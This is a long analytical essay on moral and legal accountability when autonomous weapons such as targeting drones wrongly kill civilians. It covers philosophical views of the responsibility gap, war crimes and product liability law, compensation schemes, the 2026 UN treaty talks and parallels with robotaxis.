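Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Kiener starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck. The driver owes the parents an explanation, an acknowledgement and perhaps an apology.

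Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything that duty required. The engineers, testers, officials and commander involved in the bus strike all had such a duty and all arguably contributed to the deaths, so the families would have many people to question.

But Kiener defines responsibility as answerability and sets blameworthiness aside, so there may still be nobody to blame. The families might hear four sincere accounts that all end with "I did my best". Those accounts would satisfy Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who was responsible and why, but prosecutors would still have nobody to charge.

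Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is. Kiener and Sparrow seem to be an example.

If dozens of people share responsibility and each contributes a little, each share may be too small to justify blaming anyone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. A hierarchy does help, because it records who had authority over what, but it helps less with a private-sector engineer outside the chain. *Uncovering the gap* argues that either individual responsibility gaps are the many-hands problem again, or people must accept that a collective can be responsible. The second option would allow the families to blame the army as a whole, even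 if no member of it deserved blame.

### Lost control and institutional choices

Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the ethical problem is unpredictability. If people cannot reliably understand a system in the setting where they plan to use it, using it is already wrong, and a simpler weapon may be better. On this view, the real fault is loss of control, and investigators should ask whether anyone should have launched the drone before they ask who is to blame for what happened to the bus.

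Those who argue that there is a responsibility gap can accept all this, since they attribute the gap to loss of control. Better control would make such deaths rarer, but it would not settle who is to blame for those that still occur. The bus is a hard case because control was fairly good. The drone made half as many wrongful engagements as soldiers would have.

Filler also argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. When machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility moves to the people who set the limits and authorise the mission. The navy likewise removes a ship's captain whose crew negligently causes a collision while the captain is asleep, because the job includes building a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision.

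Sparrow anticipated this solution. An army can always decide to blame the commander, but doing so is unjust if the commander could not control the outcome. This objection applies only partly to Filler's captain, who could control how the crew was trained. But unlike the crew, the people behind the bus strike were not negligent, so the comparison does not identify anyone for the army to remove.

Filler and Sparrow agree that people choose whether to field autonomous weapons. Sparrow concludes that they should not field them if nobody can fairly be blamed. Filler replies that refusing can also be wrong, because a commander who rejects a more precise weapon accepts civilian deaths that it could have prevented.

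### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear after the bus strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whose intention, knowledge or control makes them blameworthy | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody could have predicted this mistake |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The commander cannot tell the families why the software took a bus for a carrier |
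| Public accountability | Officials who explain their conduct to a public forum | The ministry says that the software and the test results are the company's secrets |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers think civilian safety is the army's job, and the officers assume the engineers dealt with it |

Public accountability is formal, while moral accountability is the everyday expectation that people explain their actions to each other. Active responsibility applies before anything goes wrong, so an army can look for a gap in it while a drone is still in development.

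Large organisations also create these gaps, even without machines that learn. For example, the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, which leaves a gap in public accountability after a largely human error.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that explained its decisions might help the commander answer the families, but it would not make a secretive ministry publish its test results. A full public report would leave the culpability gap open if everyone had taken reasonable care. An open culpability gap is also dangerous because people who want someone to punish may settle for a scapegoat, and the operator in the moral crumple zone is the easiest one to find.

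### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", an account that Santoni de Sio developed with van den Hoven. It does not require a person to approve every shot. It sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
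- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

An operator who approves a target every few seconds without understanding the software could fail to meet either condition. A drone that searches an empty stretch of desert for five minutes, even with nobody watching, might meet both if its commander knows its weaknesses.

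The commander had good reason to spare the bus, but the drone did not respond to that reason, so tracking failed on this occasion. Tracking had worked in 99.9% of the trial flights, however, and the tracking condition alone does not specify how often a system may fail before people lose meaningful control of it.

Tracing depends on who knew what. If the testers knew that the drone had never encountered a loaded bus but nobody told the commander, then no one had both the testers' knowledge and the commander's authority. Opaque software makes tracing harder because, as Wood and Rebera point out, users may not know which mistakes are possible and so cannot set limits to prevent them.

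An organisation can also appear to meet these conditions without meeting them. Longo warns that institutions turn principles such as meaningful human control into audit trails and checklists, which may demonstrate control without supporting anyone's judgement. If a commander signed the statement "I understand this system" but could not name three situations in which it fails, the signature would not meet the tracing condition.

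### A proof that accountability can be impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the question with mathematics. They ask whether it is always possible to divide responsibility among the members of a group of people and AI agents, and they require any fair division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only members who causally affected the outcome get a share.
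- **Foreseeability bound:** no member's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member gets more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to one.

They prove that no division can satisfy all four if the group contains a feedback loop of people and machines and the machines in it are too autonomous. Each machine's autonomy score is the product of two numbers between zero and one. The first is the chance that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If *Λ* is the lowest score among the machines in such loops, and the smallest loop has *k* members, the division is impossible when

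*Λ* > 1 − 1/*k*

In the proof, each member's share of responsibility is at most 1 − *Λ* because the machines' independence limits how well anyone in the loop can predict the outcome. The *k* members together can therefore take at most *k*(1 − *Λ*). In a loop of three with *Λ* = 0.7, that is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also made the machines more predictable.

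Many military chains lack the required loop. If a commander launches drones and nobody influences them until the attack is over, the chain runs one way, and Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt it no matter how autonomous the drones are. A loop would exist if an operator's vetoes changed which targets the software proposed later in the same attack.

With one operator and one machine, the threshold is 0.5. The machine would exceed it only if, more than half the time, it acted outside what the operator would approve, and no sensible army would field such a machine. Tibebu and Shemtaga also use the same number for the weight of the machine's own policy in its behaviour. A drone that flies itself but nearly always does what its commander wants would score low on the first measure and high on the second, so it is unclear which side of the threshold it falls on.

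The proof also assumes that only members of the loop can affect the outcome. In a real army, the commander who ordered the launch and the officials who approved the fleet are outside the loop, but they affected whether the bus was hit.

The foreseeability bound is the least plausible of the axioms. Someone who loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger has a one in six chance of killing them. If the stranger dies, the axiom allows the shooter at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest. The same problem affects the exempt one-way chains. If four people each foresaw a 0.1% chance of the bus strike, together they could bear at most 0.4% of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one, which is false for rare accidents.

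They checked their result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this shows the model is consistent, not that real systems resemble it. They note that the impossibility disappears if a group as a whole may satisfy the causal requirement. The theorem is therefore better evidence against dividing all responsibility among individuals according to what each could predict than against military accountability in general.

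### What ten thousand launches make foreseeable

Officials who approve a large fleet can foresee harms that the commanders launching parts of it may not expect. Suppose 200 commanders each launch 50 of the 10,000 drones in the earlier example. Each commander has about a 5% chance of causing at least one wrongful engagement, and can honestly say that they expected none. But the officials who approved the fleet should have expected about ten, and at least one was almost certain if the failures are independent. Even under Tibebu and Shemtaga's strict bound, an official who was almost certain that the fleet would wrongly attack someone could bear nearly all the responsibility for that outcome.

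The officials can therefore be responsible for about ten wrongful engagements even though nobody could have foreseen the one that hit the bus.

Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote. Knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors, so Matthias considers such statistics useless for deciding who is responsible. This objection is fair when applied to one lift on a single occasion, but weaker when applied to a decision to buy 10,000 drones. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a society may adopt a risky technology because its benefits outweigh the risks, but whoever makes that decision can make it badly.

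The officials are responsible for the ten wrongful engagements, but whether they are to blame depends on what else they could have done. Suppose a better camera would have halved the failure rate for $500 per drone. Fitting it to the whole fleet would have cost $5 million and prevented about five wrongful engagements, or about $1 million for each. If the officials refused without a good reason, they are to blame for about five of the ten, although nobody can say which five. If no improvement was feasible and every alternative would have killed more civilians, they owe the families an explanation but may not deserve blame.

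If the drones share a common fault, the officials have accepted a small chance of a catastrophe instead of about ten separate errors, and they have to justify that risk. If the army uses the drones in conditions that nobody tested, the officials cannot use the 0.1% figure as an excuse.

Officials might also avoid measuring the rate so they could later say they had not foreseen the deaths. Filler holds that commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. The same standard should apply to the officials who buy the system, because they can also be blamed for choosing not to find out.

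Sparrow would probably compare the fleet to anti-personnel mines. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. An official can explain to a passenger's family why the army expected about ten such strikes, but not why one of them hit this bus. But the family of someone killed by a stray shell gets much the same answer, and Sparrow accepts that the officer who fired the shell is responsible.

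For any of this to work, the acceptance of risk must be attributable to particular people, as Filler argues. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring it. A signed numerical estimate of the expected harm would be more useful than a bare declaration, because it would record what the signer knew and chose. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, but it does not require them to write down how many wrongful engagements they expect.

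An army could require a named official to sign for 10,000 drone launches and about ten expected wrongful engagements, and set a limit of 17 wrongful engagements that triggers a review. If the failures are independent and the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of reaching that limit is less than 3%. After the seventeenth, the official would have to ground the remaining drones or explain why the army should keep using them.

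## Who can be held legally responsible

An official who approves 10,000 drone launches, expecting about ten wrongful engagements, accepts responsibility for them, but no court could punish the official for the approval alone. Liability depends on what the law requires someone to prove and about whom. There are four main legal routes to liability.

| Route | Defendant | What someone must prove | Where |
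|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | A person who took part in the attack | A forbidden act, a guilty state of mind and a causal link to the harm | The International Criminal Court, a court-martial or another national court |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, control over the subordinate, knowledge or a culpable lack of it, and a failure to prevent or punish | The same courts |
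| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | Conduct that belongs to the state and breaks an international obligation | Usually negotiation between governments, sometimes an international court |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm | A national civil court |

The legal routes lead to different results even in a single case. Suppose an American company retrains the recognition software in its one-way drones to find tanks under camouflage nets. The company's tests reveal no new errors, and a US Army technician installs the update without repeating the army's field trials. Three days later, a commander sends a drone to search a foreign road for enemy armour. The drone mistakes a tractor pulling a covered trailer for a tank under a net, an error the old software would not have made, and kills a family of six.

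As of 2025, according to Bo, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. Predicting how courts would handle such a case is therefore partly guesswork.

### War crimes and honest mistakes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Whether the commander in the tractor case committed the first crime depends mostly on what they knew and wanted.

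| State of mind | What the commander does | Enough to convict of attacking civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Sends the drone to kill the family | Yes |
| Knowledge | Knows that the drone attacks every covered trailer and that only farmers are using the road, and launches anyway | Disputed |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious risk that the drone confuses trailers with tanks, and launches without good reason | Probably not at the ICC, but other courts have accepted it |
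| Negligence | Never reads the report that describes the risk | No |
| Honest mistake | Reads every report and finds no warning | No |

Under the Rome Statute's general rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read this rule as excluding recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. In a 2008 decision that Bo cites, ICC judges required direct intent for attacks on civilians, although the general rule would seem to cover the commander who knows that only farmers are on the road.

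In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal took a broader view than the ICC, holding that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission that found possible American war crimes in Minab also relied on recklessness, so its conclusion is easier to defend under the tribunal's test than under the ICC's.

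An honest mistake is usually not a war crime because the person lacks the required intent or knowledge. A soldier who fires at a bus, believing it is a troop carrier, does not intend to attack civilians. At the International Criminal Court, the belief must be genuine but need not be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe a soldier who claims an absurd mistake. National law can be stricter. An American court-martial can try a soldier for negligent homicide or dereliction of duty, but after the Kunduz hospital attack the US military imposed only administrative penalties.

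Officials who buy 10,000 drones can be almost certain that the fleet will wrongly attack someone, but this knowledge is unlikely to make them war criminals. An army that fires 10,000 shells also knows that some will land on civilians, and legal liability depends on what the attacker aimed at and expected in each attack. The number of wrongful attacks expected from the fleet is good evidence of moral responsibility, but it does little to show that anyone directed a particular attack at civilians.

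Autonomy makes each element of a crime harder to prove. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who doubts that an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the act of the commander who used it. It is also hard to prove that a programmer's decision caused a death when months and several organisations separate the two. Courts often ask whether the result was foreseeable, and Bo warns that opaque software may make that test impossible to apply.

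Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, because people who supervise machines are more likely to fail to stop an attack than to order one. Prosecutors would also have to focus on whether the accused understood the risk of unintended harm. Relying on omissions would help in a case where an operator watched a drone approach a tractor and did nothing, but not if the drone had no radio link, because an operator who could not have stopped the drone cannot be guilty of failing to stop it.

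In the tractor case, the commander had no warning and is not a war criminal. The technician who skipped the trials might be charged with dereliction of duty if army rules clearly required them. The company's engineers did not know about the fault. Even if one of them had known, that engineer was probably trying to meet a deadline, and the ICC convicts people of assisting a crime only if they acted in order to facilitate it. The ICC tries only individuals, so it cannot try the company.

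The ICC also lacks jurisdiction over many wars. It can generally act only if the country where the crime took place or the accused's country has accepted its jurisdiction, or if the UN Security Council refers the situation. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined, so the court could try someone for the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

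### A drone is not a subordinate

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It lets a court convict a general who never ordered a massacre but knew that it was coming and did nothing. Prosecutors have to establish three things:

- The accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish it.
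- The accused knew about the crime or should have known. The Rome Statute applies this test to military commanders, while the Yugoslavia tribunal required that the superior had information that gave reason to suspect a crime.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or report it to the authorities.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one because it has no intentions, and a commander cannot court-martial it. In the tractor case, no soldier committed a war crime either, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

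The Lieber Institute analysis takes two positions on command responsibility. It first argues that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. Later it calls the doctrine a key way to hold commanders liable if they field a system they should have known was likely to attack civilians. The first position is closer to current law. The second would extend the doctrine by treating the weapon as a subordinate.

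Under that extension, oddly, a commander who personally shot a farmer through carelessness would not be guilty of a war crime, but one who carelessly launched a faulty drone might be, because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent. A state that wants to punish careless use of autonomous weapons could do so more openly by making it an offence to launch one without reasonable checks.

Command responsibility still applies when a subordinate uses an autonomous system to commit a crime. If a technician deliberately disabled a drone's person detector so that it would kill villagers, and the technician's commander ignored reports of this, a prosecutor could charge the commander.

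### What a state owes

A state is responsible for a wrong if the conduct was its own and broke one of its international obligations. This rule appears in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under the articles, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct, even if soldiers exceed their orders. There is no general requirement to prove intent.

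The Lieber Institute argues that an autonomous system's unpredictable actions are difficult to attribute to a state. This seems overstated for a drone that soldiers launched, because the launch was the army's act, just as it would be with a missile that malfunctioned. Attribution is harder if a militia launched the drone, if hackers took control of it, or if the wreckage does not show whose it was.

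Showing that the state broke a rule is usually the harder part. The duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible. If an army does that and still makes a reasonable mistake, many governments would say that the state broke no rule and owes no reparation. A claimant therefore need not prove intent, but in practice often has to show that someone failed to take a feasible precaution.

In the tractor case, one such precaution was to repeat the army's field trials after the update. Nobody did, though the trials might have exposed the fault. The United States would probably reply that the company's tests were adequate. If it lost that argument, it would owe full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal acknowledgement or apology.

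The family's relatives still have no court where they can make the United States pay. Their government could take up the claim, but the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can decide a case only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. If the relatives sued in their own country, the United States could claim immunity. In 2012, the International Court of Justice upheld that immunity for the acts of armed forces when it ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for crimes in the Second World War.

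Some claims end in payment. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice after USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

Relatives of the people killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia can instead submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The register accepts claims for deaths that Russia caused and records them for a separate compensation body, but it does not pay them itself.

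### Suing the manufacturer

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as bad soldering in a camera. A design defect is present in every copy, and the claimant often has to show that a safer design was feasible. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. The faulty update is most like a design defect because every drone that received it had the same fault. However, American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

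The relatives could prove the cause directly if they had both versions of the software and the drone's last pictures. An expert would run both versions on the pictures and show that only the new one labeled the tractor as a tank. But the pictures probably burned with the drone, and the software is probably secret. The Lieber Institute notes that claimants may find it almost impossible to get the evidence when a system's architecture and training data are classified.

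A military contractor also has a defence that the maker of a civilian tractor does not. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash into the sea but drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

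- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

These conditions are awkward to apply to a neural network because nobody can write a specification for how it should classify every vehicle. The army might instead specify that the software must recognise at least 90% of tanks and mistake no more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If the update stayed within those limits, the company could argue that the tractor was one of the errors the army had accepted. If the software now mistook 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, the drone would not meet the specification and the company would lose this defence.

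Under the contract terms that the June 2026 White House memorandum calls for, government approval should make updates safer, but it would also help a company meet the first condition. Officials who approved an update without examining it could unintentionally protect its maker from claims by the people it harmed.

The other American defence concerns combat. The US government allows some negligence lawsuits against itself, but not claims arising from the combatant activities of its forces in wartime. Courts have extended this protection to some contractors. When relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system, a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that American law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people against whom the military directs force,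 even by mistake.

*Koohi* closely resembles the tractor case, because in both the military attacked civilians it had misidentified and relatives blamed the weapon's maker. The combat defence is weaker if the company did something the military had not authorised, such as sending the update directly to the drones. Relatives might have a better chance in another country's courts, especially in Europe, where new product liability rules expressly cover software. But they would then have to collect the money from an American company with few assets there.

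### Who is left liable

No individual in the tractor case is likely to be prosecuted for a war crime. The United States is probably legally liable for failing to take a feasible precaution, but no court can make it pay without its consent. The company has a good chance of avoiding liability, although it built the fault into the drone. The relatives would most likely receive a voluntary payment from the army, or nothing.

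Small changes to the facts would alter this considerably.

| Added fact | Effect on liability |
|---|---|
| The commander had read reports of two similar strikes that week | The commander could face a court-martial, and perhaps a war crimes charge in a court that accepts recklessness |
| A company engineer knew about the fault, and the army did not | The company could lose the *Boyle* defence because it gave no warning, though the combat defence might still protect it |
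| The company installed the update without permission | Both of the company's defences become weaker |
| The army repeated every trial and found nothing | The claim against the United States becomes weaker, because the army took the obvious precaution |

If the army had repeated every trial, it would have behaved better, but the family would still have died and their relatives would have less chance of compensation. All the existing routes to compensation have this weakness, because each depends on showing that someone did something wrong or that a product was defective.

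### Heller and Bo on unpunished mistakes

This difficulty is the legal side of the responsibility gap. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in a 2023 article that the gap is a weak objection to autonomous weapons because human warfare has one too. In Bo's summary, a soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile is not a criminal if it malfunctions and kills civilians, and neither is a soldier who attacks a vehicle while honestly believing it to be an enemy tank. In Heller's view, accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects better target recognition to make these gaps smaller.

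Bo agrees that the law leaves most mistakes in war unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. Bo attributes it to laws that mainly criminalise intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some civilian deaths are unavoidable. Calling a strike a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole organisation. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe a targeting process in which analysts can blame the commander for pressing them and the commander can blame the intelligence. If AI is added to this process, everyone involved can blame it too.

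Bo also rejects Heller's comparison. Error rates measured in testing may not hold in a new war, there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, and states have not agreed what error rate, such as 50% or 70%, would make a weapon indiscriminate. Counting human and machine errors separately can also mislead, since a person may make the final mistake only because earlier flaws in the system had made it inevitable. Bo, citing Jonathan Kwik, calls this a "forced error".

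They disagree partly about how to measure a gap. In the earlier example, soldiers make 20 wrongful engagements, five through carelessness, and drones make ten, none through carelessness. If national courts punished every careless soldier, 15 of the soldiers' mistakes and all ten of the drones' would go unpunished. The drones' gap is therefore smaller by number but larger as a share of mistakes, at 100% rather than 75%. Someone who cares mainly about how many people die without anyone answering for it should prefer the drones in this example, but someone who thinks every family should have a fair chance of seeing a culprit punished may not.

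Heller is right that an objection to autonomous weapons in particular has to compare them with human soldiers. If soldiers make more mistakes and escape punishment for most of them, banning the weapons could leave civilians worse off. But the comparison gives no reason to keep the existing gap in accountability. An army that bought the weapons could also investigate its soldiers' mistakes more seriously and punish officials who skipped tests.

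Bo writes less about what should replace the current law. She calls for courts and governments to rethink the forbidden act, the required state of mind and the causal link, and predicts more emphasis on omissions and risk. Bo acknowledges that such a change could also put more operators in the moral crumple zone, and points to air crashes in which investigators and courts kept blaming pilots even though automation had taken over much of the flying.

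### Paying without proof of fault

Criminal law may be the wrong tool for accidents. If a car crash kills someone, the family can usually seek compensation whether or not the driver goes to prison. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a similar division for war in a 2016 article, arguing that states should pay when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war, even if nobody acted with criminal intent. Crootof's 2022 article, *War Torts*, extended the idea to any weapon and to lawful as well as unlawful attacks that harm civilians. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation.

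Under the 2022 version, the tractor case would be fairly simple. The relatives would have to show that an American drone killed the family and that the victims were civilians. They would not need the source code, the commander's messages or proof that the trials would have exposed the fault. The state could then try to recover the money from the company, and would have much better access to the evidence than the relatives do.

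Such a scheme would give states a financial reason to prevent accidents, but only if the payments were large enough. In the earlier example, better cameras cost about $1 million for each wrongful engagement they prevented. Suppose each wrongful engagement kills six people.

| Payment per death | Payment per wrongful engagement | Would the cameras save money? |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000, as the US military paid after Kunduz | $36,000 | No |
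| $150,000, the lower Flight 655 rate | $900,000 | Not quite |
| $300,000, the higher Flight 655 rate | $1.8 million | Yes |

A token payment would therefore help the relatives a little without making the next attack any safer. The source of the money also matters, because the officials who chose the cheaper camera might never notice a payment from the treasury but would be affected by a charge to the drone programme's own budget.

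The strongest objection is that states would have to agree to the scheme, and those that fight most have the least reason to. A country defending itself in its own towns could also face heavy liability for lawful attacks while the aggressor ignored the scheme. An enemy might place military equipment among civilians partly to make each strike more expensive. And a rich state might come to see payment as permission to risk other people's lives. Crootof responds to this last worry that payments would complement war crimes trials, not replace them.

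A commission can process a very large number of claims. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council created one that eventually paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council could take the money from its oil revenue, whereas no one has that power over the United States or Russia.

A narrower scheme looks more achievable. A state could promise to pay fixed, published amounts when its autonomous weapons kill civilians, regardless of fault, and leave other attacks to the existing rules. This would be somewhat arbitrary, since the family of someone killed by a drone would receive more than the family of someone killed by a shell. But the state creating the new risk would pay for part of the harm, and a government could start without waiting for a treaty.

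### Two more years of treaty talks

The states trying to write a treaty on autonomous weapons are working on rules for their use, not on compensation. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The talks ran until 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to KPBS's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026).

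The parties to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but they have not agreed on whether it will be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that a group of governmental experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

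Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes.

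The number of states that support a treaty on autonomous weapons depends on how support is measured. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) republished a news summary that put the figure at nearly 100 by November. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty, so the smaller figures are a better guide to who might sign.

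Russia opposes new restrictions. In September its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that such weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. These remarks appear in a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the first day in November, Russia delayed the conference by objecting to its agenda.

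The United States also holds that existing law is sufficient, and proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says it had earlier objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", calling it a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately drew out the talks while the American delegation looked for a text everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays that account, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

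The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty. In August the ICRC (2026) recommended adding to the text now under discussion the limits on targets it had proposed in 2021, including the ban on targeting people. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS, "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," and said that the commander remains accountable.

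The governmental experts agree with Hinds on that point. Their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It would require states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States would also have to maintain effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations of the law of war. A weaker provision, which uses "should" instead of "must", covers training, instructions and understandable controls.

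These provisions would not create a new crime, an international investigator or a right to compensation. Armies would still investigate themselves, as the United States is doing over Minab. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, welcomed the statement about machines but argued that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The draft does not resolve what should happen if people lack that control.

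The experts changed the text before adopting their final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others had references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development removed, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Losing traceability matters for liability because someone who cannot trace an error to an update, an order or an operator will struggle to prove a case against anyone.

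The experts made progress on definitions. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that chooses targets from a category is autonomous, while an attack on a particular formation that personnel have identified is different. The American directive draws a similar line but relies partly on intention. If the chair's reading lasts, a state could not exempt a weapon from the rules just by declaring a more modest purpose for it.

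The December 2025 draft says that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. If that were binding, the government of the relatives in the tractor case could point to an unreviewed update instead of arguing about which precautions were feasible. That government would still need a court whose jurisdiction the United States had accepted.

Even the stronger wording may add little. Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey stated for the record that the paragraphs containing "must" only restate each state's existing duties. It added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, which an expert would need to compare the old software with the new.

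## Lessons for self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars have more in common with autonomous weapons than any other civilian machine does. They can kill people, thousands of them run the same software, and most have nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, had 4,488 of them in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But people injured by these cars can usually sue, unlike the relatives in the tractor case, and a regulator can order the cars off the road.

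### Where a car may drive itself

An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a self-driving vehicle is approved to drive itself. It limits a car much as rules of engagement written in advance limit a drone.

| | Rules for the 50 drones | Operational design domain of a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A box of 4 km by 3 km | Mapped streets in approved areas |
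| Conditions | 06:00 to 06:30 | Kinds of road, speeds and weather |
| If the software is unsure | Hold fire | Slow down, stop or ask a remote worker |
| If the radio link fails | Fly to an empty field and disarm | Carry on alone, or stop in a safe place |
| Who can widen the limits | The commander | The company, with a regulator's approval |

The last row is an important difference. An officer can enlarge a drone's search box in a few seconds, whereas Waymo's expansion in California went through two regulators. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain, which added San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission then had to approve the company's updated passenger safety plan, and did so almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*,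 2026).

The comparison with military drones also fails because road users are not enemies. Most people want cars to detect them, and road builders add signs and lines to make streets easy to read. Last month's failure rate is therefore a fair guide to next month's on similar roads, whereas an enemy can make a drone's tested failure rate meaningless within days. Driving also never requires deciding whether a military advantage justifies a death.

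A car can often deal with uncertainty by stopping, which usually delays its passengers by a few minutes, but when a drone holds fire, a tank may survive to attack soldiers.

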